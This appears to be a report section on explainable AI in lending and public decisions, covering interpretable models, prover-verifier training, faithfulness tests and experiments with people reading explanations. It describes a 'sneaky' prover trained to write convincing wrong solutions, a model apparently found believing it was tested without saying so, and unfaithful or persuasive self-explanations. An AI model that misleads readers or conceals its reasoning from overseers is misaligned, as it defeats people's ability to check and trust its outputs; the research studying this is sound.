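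Making models legible can improve their predictions, as it did in a project on electrical failures in New York City. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Because the researchers could read their models, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

Some of the methods that Rudin recommends put an explicit price on simplicity. They look for the model that minimizes

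share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the method adds a rule only if the rule prevents at least one error per hundred training cases. An agency that set λ would be stating how much accuracy it would give up for a shorter model.

In 2022, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested the claim on public policy data in *It's Just Not That Simple*. They trained seven kinds of model on two problems: predicting which Portuguese students would fail, so that a school could offer them tutoring, and predicting which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which ones to inspect. They assumed that the authorities could deal with only 25% of the students or houses, so they measured precision, the share of correct predictions, among the 25% that each model ranked highest.

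*Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) uses national records to predict which students in Denmark would complete their degrees. It compares logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, with several more complex models, including a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It measures performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen graduate above a randomly chosen dropout, so guessing scores 50%.

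| Study | Prediction and measure | Best interpretable model | Best complex model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell and colleagues | Student failure, overall accuracy | 88% | 89% |
| Bell and colleagues | Student failure, precision in top 25% | 77% | 77% |
| Bell and colleagues | House price, overall accuracy | 88% | 89% |
| Bell and colleagues | House price, precision in top 25% | 78% | 85% |
| Nielsen and colleagues | Degree completion, AUC | 68.5% | 69.6% |

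Most of these gaps are about one percentage point or less, as Rudin would predict. More complex models can also be less accurate. An older type of neural network scored only 67.4% on the Danish data, below logistic regression. The exception is the seven-point gap for houses. If the assessors inspected 1,000 of the top-ranked houses, the complex model would be correct for about 850 and the best interpretable model for about 780. The two models differ by only three points in overall accuracy, so an agency that looked only at that measure could miss most of the difference.

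Small gaps between models can also be expensive at scale. Nielsen and colleagues compared ways of choosing whom to turn away if universities admitted 10% fewer students. Using logistic regression instead of the current rankings would raise government revenue by an estimated $86 million a year. The transformer would produce 136 more graduates than logistic regression, worth another $31 million. The simple model provides almost three quarters of the transformer's benefit, and whether the rest is worth having depends partly on the law. Nielsen and colleagues think logistic regression could comply with the EU's AI Act, but are unsure whether a transformer could.

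Giving up accuracy for simplicity doesn't necessarily improve understanding. When Bell and colleagues asked people to predict models' outputs, those working with complex models did about as well as those working with interpretable ones.

According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), generalized additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when the dataset is small, but they do worse when the result depends mainly on interactions among many inputs. Suppose late payments predict default only among people who have a low income, a long loan and a new job. A model that adds up one curve per input, or even one term per pair of inputs, cannot represent this pattern exactly. A rule list could, but with many such patterns the list would become too long to follow.

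### Training language models to write checkable answers

A language model's output may be a whole argument, so its readers have to judge the reasoning as well as the answer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on grade-school mathematics problems, rewarding only right answers (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). They gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. As training went on, the model solved more problems, but it began to solve each one in several ways at once and eventually wrote largely unintelligible text. The contractors became slower and less accurate.

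Kirchner and colleagues then tried a training method with two models, a large "prover" that writes solutions and a much smaller "verifier" that scores them. It works in rounds:

1. The verifier sees correct and incorrect solutions and learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. The prover writes new solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, its task is to write correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, its task is to write wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
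3. The researchers, who know the right answers, reward the prover for solutions that both fit its role and score well.
4. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start another round.

The reward for each solution depends on how its score compares with the average for that problem. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 3, 1, 0 and −2, with an average of 0.5. The first solution is 2.5 above average, so in the helpful role it earns 2.5 if it is correct and −2.5 if it is wrong. The second is 0.5 above average, so it earns 0.5 or −0.5. The other two are below average and earn −1 each, whether or not they are correct. The helpful prover is therefore penalized more for a convincing error than for an unconvincing one. In the sneaky role, the signs for the first two solutions are reversed.

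The verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover solved more problems. The contractors also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, which ended up about as easy to check as solutions from before training. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions a small model could check were also easier for people to check. In a pilot study with some design flaws, the contractors became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, so the training also produced a model that was better at misleading people.

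The helpful prover never became as accurate as the model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the helpful prover solved 60% of problems, while the other model solved 80%. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss a "legibility tax", but suspected that it was higher than necessary because their model had to use the same text to find the answer and to present it. They suggested letting one model solve the problem and training another to rewrite the solution.

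In February 2026, Kim and Lee first trained a "solver" purely for correctness. They then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions without changing the answers, again with a sneaky counterpart and a small verifier. The translator received a positive reward only if the solver's answer was right and the translator both kept that answer and convinced the verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone was right 57.0% of the time and the solver with the translator 56.9%. Their version of the original method was right only 22.3% of the time.

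The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, but it is less clear whether people could follow the results. Kim and Lee observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, but they didn't test them on people. They also concede that the original method may have done badly partly because they didn't let the prover reason before writing its solution. Their solver was a small model from 2023, and grade-school mathematics is much easier than the problems that AI systems now solve. Mathematicians are in effect trying the same approach with Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by writing versions that people can follow.

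A translated solution justifies an answer without explaining how the solver reached it. Kim and Lee call their translator "faithful" when it gives the same answer as the solver, even if its reasoning is completely different. This may be fine for a mathematics problem, where a valid argument is enough, but it would be useless to someone who suspects that a lender's model used race. Both methods also need training problems with known answers, which welfare offices rarely have for questions such as whether a claimant had a "reasonable" excuse for missing an appointment.

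### Staff time and delay

Researchers have published fewer figures on staff time than on accuracy. Building an interpretable model can take longer because someone has to decide which inputs are meaningful and what "simple" should mean for the problem. Rudin accepts that many organizations have no analysts trained to do this, but argues that for high-stakes decisions the analysts' time costs less than a flawed model. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce sparse models, with few terms or rules, also took significantly longer to train. Even so, the method behind Rudin's three rules found the best possible list for the Florida data in under a minute.

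Complex models can also create work. If clerks make mistakes in 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS assessments will contain at least one error because the form is so long. Someone then has to find these errors, or the court will rely on a wrong score. The three-rule model needs only age, sex and number of prior offences. But it would be hard to sell, so Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for models they release to the public.

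In one of the few estimates of administrative costs, Nielsen and colleagues' Danish study, an admissions algorithm is expected to cost $1 million to set up and $16.6 million a year to run. Of the annual cost, $15.6 million comes from officials overriding the algorithm and choosing students who are less likely to graduate. That is about half of what the government would lose by using logistic regression instead of the transformer. Officials who understood the model might override it more wisely, but the estimate doesn't show whether they would.

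The time needed to read an output depends mostly on its length. At 238 words a minute, a bank employee could read 10,000 refusal letters of 300 words each in about 210 hours. If each of the 17 million lines in the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis took as long to read as ten words of ordinary prose, one person would need almost 12,000 hours, or about seven working years, to read it once. Requiring someone to read such a proof before anyone used the result would cause a long delay, even if it didn't make the proof less accurate.

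### Where the cost is small and where it is large

Requiring explainable outputs probably loses almost no accuracy for most decisions that rest on a moderate number of meaningful facts, as in much of credit scoring and benefits administration. None of the accuracy figures above come from credit or benefits files, but the data have the same form. As of 2018, Rudin, who has worked on financial risk, had not found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. The loss is more likely to matter when an agency has to pick a small group from a long list, as the tax assessors do, or when many inputs interact.

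The loss is larger for images and open-ended text. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, but argues that researchers can build some kinds of interpretability into these models without losing accuracy. People have some of the same difficulty explaining their own judgments. Kirchner and colleagues point out that people easily recognize a face but struggle to put into words why it belongs to a particular person. If a rule demanded a complete and readable account of a large language model, the model would have to be replaced with a much less capable system.

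For answers that people can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, how much is lost depends on what is required. Very little may be lost if a second model can write a justification afterwards, but Kirchner and colleagues' result suggests that the loss is substantial if the model must do its own reasoning in a form people can follow.

Rudin proposes two rules that would take these differences into account. The stricter one would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. The weaker rule seems the better starting point, because few institutions know how much they lose by requiring a model that people can read. With a figure like Denmark's 136 graduates, a ministry could decide openly whether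 to accept that loss.

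## Tests of whether stated reasons are the real ones

An institution that uses a complex model has to explain its outputs with a post-hoc method or an explanation generated by the model, and nobody can tell just by reading such an explanation whether it gives the real reasons for the output. Researchers therefore change a factor that the explanation cites to see whether the output changes, and change a factor that it omits to see whether the output stays the same.

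Suppose the bank still uses its points formula, and its letter gives late payments as the only reason for refusing the applicant who scored 60. An auditor changes the three late payments to one and reruns the formula. The score rises to 72, above the pass mark of 65, so late payments mattered. The auditor then restores the original record and raises the monthly income from €2,400 to €3,000. The score again rises to 72, so the letter omitted income, even though a change in income alone could have reversed the decision.

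But an auditor who looks only at the decision can miss factors that strongly affect the score. Someone who earns €1,500 a month and has six late payments scores 24. Clearing all six would raise the score to 60, and doubling the income instead would raise it to 54, but the bank would refuse either way, so neither factor would seem to matter. To avoid this mistake, the auditor has to look at the score as well as the decision, or change both factors together.

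### What a faithful attribution leaves out

The same kind of test works for a feature attribution. Income and late payments each account for half of the 24 points between the refused applicant and an average one, who has €3,000 a month, one late payment and a score of 84:

Income: 20 × (2.4 − 3.0) = −12

Late payments: −6 × (3 − 1) = −12

Both figures pass, because giving the applicant the average income adds 12 points, giving them the average payment record adds another 12, and doing both closes the gap. The attribution is completely faithful for this formula and this comparison.

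If one of the three late payments belonged to somebody else with the same name, the applicant should have scored 66 and received the loan. The attribution would still give −12 for late payments, because it describes what the formula did with the incorrect record. It also doesn't show whether the rule is lawful. If a new law stopped lenders from counting payments that people missed while in hospital, the refusal might become unlawful, but the attribution would stay the same.

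*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) makes the same point about hiring. An employer might use a system that predicts how long people stay in a job, take a low forecast as a sign that an applicant lacks diligence, and reject the applicant. An attribution could show exactly which facts lowered the forecast, but not whether those facts indicate a lack of diligence, since people also leave because of bad working conditions or better offers. It also could not show that a low forecast is a good reason to reject someone.

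### Two accounts that fit the same data

More data would not necessarily help the employer. Two accounts of what lies behind the data can fit every observation and still disagree, which statisticians call a problem of identification. Mukundan and colleagues write o for everything on record and z for a hidden attribute or mechanism. Any account of how the two are related, q(z|o), gives a joint distribution

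p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z|o)

and adding this up over all values of z gives p(o) again, whatever q is. The records therefore cannot show which q is right.

Suppose 100 borrowers each had three late payments, and 30 of them defaulted. One analyst thinks 27 of the defaulters were careless with money. Another thinks only 3 were careless and the other 27 had employers who paid them irregularly. Both accounts imply 30 defaults and 70 repayments, so a million more records of the same kind would not show which is right. The bank would need a different kind of evidence, such as the dates employers paid wages, or an assumption it could defend.

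An accurate forecast can also rest on a misleading number. Suppose that each late payment by itself adds 2 percentage points to the risk of default, and irregular pay adds 10. Suppose also that with each additional late payment, the share of people who have irregular pay rises by 0.3. A bank that records only late payments will find that each one adds

2 + 10 × 0.3 = 5 points

The 5-point figure is useful for prediction, but 3 of those points come from irregular pay. A faithful explanation of the bank's model would report the full 5 points.

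An auditor may be unable to tell from past decisions which factors a model relies on. If well-paid applicants all live in the same few postcodes, a network that relies on income and one that relies on postcode might have made identical decisions. An auditor who can run the network can tell which factor it uses by inventing a well-paid applicant with a different postcode. But tests of this kind can't detect every difference. One network might estimate gender from a person's purchases and then lower the score of anyone who is probably a woman. Another might lower the score by the same amount for the same purchases without estimating gender. Any given application would get the same score from both, so an auditor would have to look inside the networks to tell them apart.

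### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

Researchers have turned the simple idea of changing a factor into many different measures. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare eight of them and show that two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Among these measures are comprehensiveness, which depends on what happens when a tester removes the cited factors, and sufficiency, which depends on what happens when the tester keeps only those factors:

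Comprehensiveness = s(all factors) − s(all except the cited factors)

Sufficiency = s(all factors) − s(only the cited factors)

Here s is a score that rises with the strength of the case for the decision, such as a risk score when a bank refuses a loan. If an explanation is faithful, removing the factors it cites should lower s sharply (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only those factors should lower s very little (low sufficiency).

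One of Shanklin and colleagues' examples is an applicant with four problems. Missed payments add 3 to the risk score and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and high utilization, which means using most of one's available credit, add 4 together but nothing separately. The total is 9.5, and the lender's notice has room for two reasons. Their figures give these results for two possible notices:

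| Reasons on the notice | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| Missed payments and high utilization | 7 | 6.5 |

The notice that mentions utilization scores better on comprehensiveness, because correcting utilization removes the entire effect of 4 that high utilization and a short history produce together. It scores worse on sufficiency, because high utilization adds nothing without a short history.

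The method used to choose reasons can affect what an applicant finds out. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing them with Shapley values, the idea behind SHAP. In one example, a short credit history and high credit utilization add 4 points to an applicant's risk score only when both are present. The method assigns 2 points to each, so the notice would list missed payments and inquiries, which have larger values. Yet correcting the utilization figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed problem. If that figure was a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it. Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that lenders should always list the single correction that would help most. When either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so a notice based on single corrections would leave out both.

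They also argue that a notice should compare the applicant with people close to the approval line, because it has to explain why the bank refused the loan rather than approving it. The Wells Fargo illustration instead uses a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor. A comparison near the line seems more useful, but the bank can still choose which person who narrowly passed to use. It could blame only late payments by picking someone with the same income, or only income by picking someone with the same payment record. Using the average of everyone who narrowly passed, as one example in the official commentary on US credit rules does, at least stops the bank from choosing the comparison.

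Shanklin and colleagues conclude that these measures disagree mostly because they test different claims, rather than because they measure the same thing badly. A list of reasons can mean that the decision depended on them, or that they would have been enough by themselves to produce it. If a rule requires "faithful" explanations without specifying which meaning applies, a lender can choose whichever measure its explanations pass.

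### Predicting a model from its own reasons

A language model's self-explanation is harder to test than a list of factors, because it may be vague or give a general principle. Researchers used to plant a cue in the question, such as a hint at a wrong answer, and check whether the model admitted to using it. Newer models seldom fall for such cues, so these tests now reveal little. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, developed a test that still works when the model makes no mistakes. It has four steps:

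1. A language model reads a short description of a person, answers a yes/no question, such as whether the person has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers find a real record in the same dataset that differs in one or two facts.
3. Another model predicts how the original model will answer for this new record, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with the answer that the original model actually gives.

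If the explanation is faithful, it should improve the predictions. Mayne and colleagues measure the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, they close a third of the gap to perfect prediction.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Five other models made the predictions. Explanations raised average accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and closed 11% to 37% of the gap.

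Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as a Claude model's explanation in place of a GPT model's. The models' own explanations did better in all five model families, closing 30% to 36% of the gap, compared with 28% to 33% for the replacements. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, which seems right, but the advantage is small. The replacements provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, although they came from models with no access to the workings of the model they were explaining. Most of the benefit probably arises because capable models weigh the facts in similar ways, so a sensible reason from one is a fair guide to another.

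Some explanations made predictions worse. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate was about 7% for the leading models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but when the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

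Across the income cases, however, misleading explanations were more common when the two records differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues therefore think the problem comes mostly from models' difficulty describing how they use the relevant facts, rather than from a tendency to hide social bias. Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of the problem. For two models that the researchers ran repeatedly, knowing the most likely answer to every question could have closed 78% and 91% of the gap, while the explanations closed about 35%.

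These are averages, and the results vary widely by subject, from 6% of the gap for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. If the 7% rate applied to lending, a bank that used a language model to write 10,000 refusal letters could expect about 700 seriously misleading ones, and it would not know which they were.

### Supplying the fact that was missing

If the stated reason for a refusal is that the file lacks some fact, it is easy to test by adding the fact and asking again. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) applied this test to reasons for rejecting possible answers to quiz questions. In one question, Llama-3.1-8B had to say which film's director died later. It rejected *The Hole in the Wall*, saying that the film's profile did not mention the director's death. The model switched to that film when Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director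 had died in 2010, but kept its original answer when the added sentence was an irrelevant one about Chilean football.

The irrelevant sentence is an important control, because any change to a text might affect a model's choice. Rastogi also added both sentences to an option that the model had not mentioned. He used six open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. The table counts the questions on which only one of two edits made the model switch to the edited option:

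| Edits compared | Three models, four options | Three other models, four options | First three models, six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact vs irrelevant sentence, both added to the rejected option | 25 vs 7* | 10 vs 6 | 32 vs 15 |
| Missing fact vs irrelevant sentence, both added to an unmentioned option | 17 vs 6 | 13 vs 4 | 22 vs 5* |
| Irrelevant sentence added to the rejected option vs to an unmentioned option | 19 vs 9 | 11 vs 9 | 36 vs 9* |

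*Statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The 25 to 7 result gives an odds ratio of 3.57 and suggests that the stated reason sometimes mattered. But it comes from only 32 of about 380 questions. On the rest, the missing fact and the irrelevant sentence had the same effect. The result also didn't clearly replicate with the other three models, and it weakened when Rastogi looked only at similarly fluent sentences.

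The clearest result, 36 to 9, came from adding an irrelevant sentence to one of the options. Rastogi found that this was more likely to make the model choose that option if the model had just rejected it, perhaps because it was already the runner-up. Without this control, a tester could easily mistake the effect of adding any text for proof that the stated reason was real. Many of the stated reasons were also plainly false. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the profile already included the fact that the model listed as missing.

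Small errors in a test can also change its results. In 17% of the responses that Rastogi could check, his software at first recorded the option a model had rejected as the one it had chosen. Uncorrected, this error would have produced six significant results instead of four. He concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reasons caused the original choices.

### Why the findings conflict

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, are more sceptical than Mayne and colleagues. They describe self-explanations as highly plausible but questionably faithful, because a model generates its explanation in the same way as its answer, without access to the process that produced the answer. Models' small advantage in explaining themselves counts against the strongest version of this claim.

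Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that changing the input is a reliable test for language models. A model can answer the same question differently each time it is run, and removing a comma can change its answer. It may also ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. Some models still judge whether a review is positive after researchers remove every word that expresses an opinion. If a tester removes the words an explanation cites and the answer stays the same, the explanation may be wrong, or the tester may have misjudged how the model works by expecting the answer to change.

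Mayne and colleagues answer some of these objections by using real records rather than artificial edits and by estimating the effect of randomness. Rastogi's finding about sentence placement makes the sensitivity objection look serious, at least for small models.

The results conflict partly because the studies tested different claims, as Shanklin and colleagues would expect. Mayne and colleagues measured whether explanations help someone predict similar cases on average, while Rastogi measured whether one particular fact would change one particular choice. A letter reporting only that an application "nearly passed" would do well on the prediction test, because the reader learns that a small improvement might be enough, but it gives no cause. The studies also used different models. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from very small models were less useful, although size made no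 consistent difference among the leading commercial ones.

A regulator comparing two companies' systems could reasonably use the prediction test. Something like Rastogi's test is more relevant to a single applicant who wants to know whether a missing document was the real reason for a refusal, but the evidence that models would pass it is weak.

### Looking inside the model

Research on a network's internal workings might show whether it estimates someone's gender while producing its output, which tests that only change inputs cannot do. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that he thought this research was close to a breakthrough. Researchers had found over 30 million internal patterns, called features, in one commercial model, and many of these features matched ideas that people recognize. They could also trace some of the steps between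 features. When someone asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature triggered a "Texas" feature, which helped to produce "Austin".

Amodei expected the field to develop an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models, within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei hoped this would help in areas such as mortgage lending, where the law requires explainable decisions and so keeps opaque models out. But he opposed making such scans compulsory at that stage, because it was unclear what a law should require companies to do. He also thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, in which case 30 million would be about 3%.

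Since then, two leading teams have moved away from trying to understand models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) describes it as a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026 and now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). One reason is that a model's written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly.

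*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a promising way to translate activations into words. The method trains two language models together. One describes a set of activations in ordinary text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain much of the information in the activations. It doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand, although they did become more informative during training. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers corroborated these findings with other methods.

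The method can also reveal that a model has inferred a user's gender or occupation from context. That would be a useful warning for a lender using a language model, but a model can hold information without using it, so an auditor would still have to alter the relevant activations and see whether the decision changed. If replacing "woman" with "man" inside the model raised an applicant's score from 60 to 66 and changed nothing else, the auditor would have good evidence that gender had affected that decision. If the score stayed at 60, the auditor would have learned much less, because the model might also represent gender elsewhere or use it only for other applicants.

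Today's tools could help a regulator show that a particular factor affected a particular output, but not prove that a model never uses a forbidden factor or that the reasons in a letter are complete. For now, a regulator would do better to require a record of specific tests, including which factors the tester changed, what comparison they used and why that comparison suited the decision. The regulator could accept evidence from inside a model as grounds for investigating a lender, but not as a reason to skip the other tests.

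## Experiments with people who read explanations

A true explanation of how a model reached its output is useful only if readers can act on it. It should help a loan officer notice when the model is wrong to recommend refusal, and help a refused applicant decide whether to complain. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on people in the loan officer's position, but their experiments on people in the applicant's position have mostly measured how fair a decision feels.

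### The average effect on decisions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 33 studies in which people classified cases. Some participants worked alone, some saw an AI system's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with an explanation. Haag compared each group's share of correct decisions and rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomization or selective reporting.

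| Comparison | Improvement, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation vs no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Recommendation and explanation vs recommendation only | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, studies with low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, studies with high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Almost all the benefit came from the AI's recommendation rather than its explanation. In one experiment with beer reviews, the standard deviation, which measures how widely participants' scores vary, was about 5 percentage points. An improvement of 0.09 standard deviations in that experiment would mean one more correct answer in about 220 reviews. In the most careful studies, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

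In most settings, explanations seem to have made little difference either way. Haag thinks the effect depends heavily on the setting, but leaving out five of the 68 comparisons removes most of the variation between studies and barely changes the average. The type of explanation didn't clearly matter. Feature attributions improved decisions by 0.11 standard deviations and similar past cases by 0.07, while counterfactuals made them worse by 0.02, and chance could account for the differences. The studies tested whether counterfactuals help someone make a decision, so they don't show whether counterfactuals in refusal letters help applicants respond.

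### When explanations help people catch errors

If an explanation makes people accept more of an AI's recommendations, both right and wrong, the gains and losses can offset each other and leave a small average effect. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this pattern in some of their tasks. They asked online workers, about 100 per condition, to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short argument for the test questions.

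Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In many earlier studies the AI was much more accurate, so anything that made people agree with it would raise their accuracy, even if it taught them nothing, and the AI would still do better without them. In one study of detecting fake reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

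On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words reached 88%. Explaining the recommended answer improved decisions on the beer reviews and the law test when the AI was right, but worsened them when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, it improved decisions by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because those errors were easy to see and participants had learned to ignore the AI. Explanations written by a person did not significantly improve accuracy either.

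Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, got a more encouraging result with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and an AI suggested an answer, which was wrong one time in five. Half of the 340 people in the first experiment saw only the suggestion, and the other half also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

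The highlighted route made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. A second experiment added 170 people who got the same route in words ("left, up, right" and so on). They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted route, and about as many as people who got no explanation.

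Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this in terms of effort. People can accept a suggestion, solve the problem themselves or check the explanation, and they tend to choose whichever seems worth the effort. Solving a large maze is hard, but checking whether a coloured line crosses a wall is easy. In a small maze, the line saves little effort, and a list of directions is tedious to check in a maze of any size. The beer reviews fit this account too. Highlighted words show that a review contains some praise, but people still have to read all of it to find out whether the praise outweighs the complaints.

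The mazes were also unusually favourable to explanations, because whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. Few real errors are so easy to see. For example, if a late payment on an applicant's file belongs to someone else with the same name, only the applicant can spot the mistake, and only if the letter lists each payment.

Experts may gain more from explanations because they can check them against what they know. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) compared experts who used an opaque AI system with experts who also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the output. The experts who saw heatmaps performed better. This fits the effort-based account, since examining one part of an image is easier than searching all of it.

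More recent results with explanations in words are less encouraging. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, enough to take someone from being right 60% of the time to about 63%. But participants overrode 40.0% of wrong recommendations without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the improvement did not come from catching errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people doing a difficult task were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing its explanation as well. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done far better by accepting every answer.

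### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

A language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer without any obvious sign of the error. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how people respond when they cannot check the answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates and gave each eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants saw a model's answers, half of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right or wrong. Each of the five conditions had 25 people.

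| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. The full reasoning made people accept many more right answers and no more wrong ones. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by only four percentage points, or about four of the roughly 100 judgments of wrong answers in each condition. Arguments on both sides gave the most promising result, a seven-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers, but that could also be chance.

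In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) found a clearer effect with a larger sample. They collected 3,000 ratings, from 1 to 5, of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. One question asks where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer is a bedroom. A language model wrote one argument for each answer (a bedroom is private and quiet) and one against it (many people share a bedroom).

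Reading an argument for a wrong answer raised its average rating by 0.47 points on questions about social situations and by 0.45 on other common-sense questions. Supporting arguments also lowered the ratings of right answers, perhaps because people start to doubt something obvious when somebody argues for it. As a result, the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers on the social questions shrank from about 1.8 points to 1.0.

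Showing both arguments did not solve the problem. The gap on the social questions was again about 1.0, and on the other questions it fell from 1.9 to 1.5. So two-sided explanations may help people who cannot tell whether an answer is right, as in the exam, but they can confuse people who would have recognized the right answer on their own. Palta and colleagues told the model which side to argue, so their results show how persuasive its arguments can be, not how often it argues for its own wrong answers. They also took the ratings without arguments from an earlier study.

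In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on the AI but did not make them more accurate on average. Their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. Persuasive explanations also made people take longer to decide and made their decision times less predictable.

iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade-press report, describes an experiment in which people screened ideas using AI recommendations. Explanations made them especially likely to follow recommendations to reject ideas, including some ideas that an expert panel thought should have gone forward. If loan officers behave the same way, explanations could lead the bank to turn away more people who would have repaid.

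Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that a medical model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor, instead of recommending one diagnosis and giving reasons for it. They point out that a doctor may recognize flawed reasoning that a layperson finds convincing, so experiments with laypeople may exaggerate the danger. The proposal is sensible for doctors, but it would be less useful to a benefits clerk who has 100 files to get through and no time to weigh two arguments about each.

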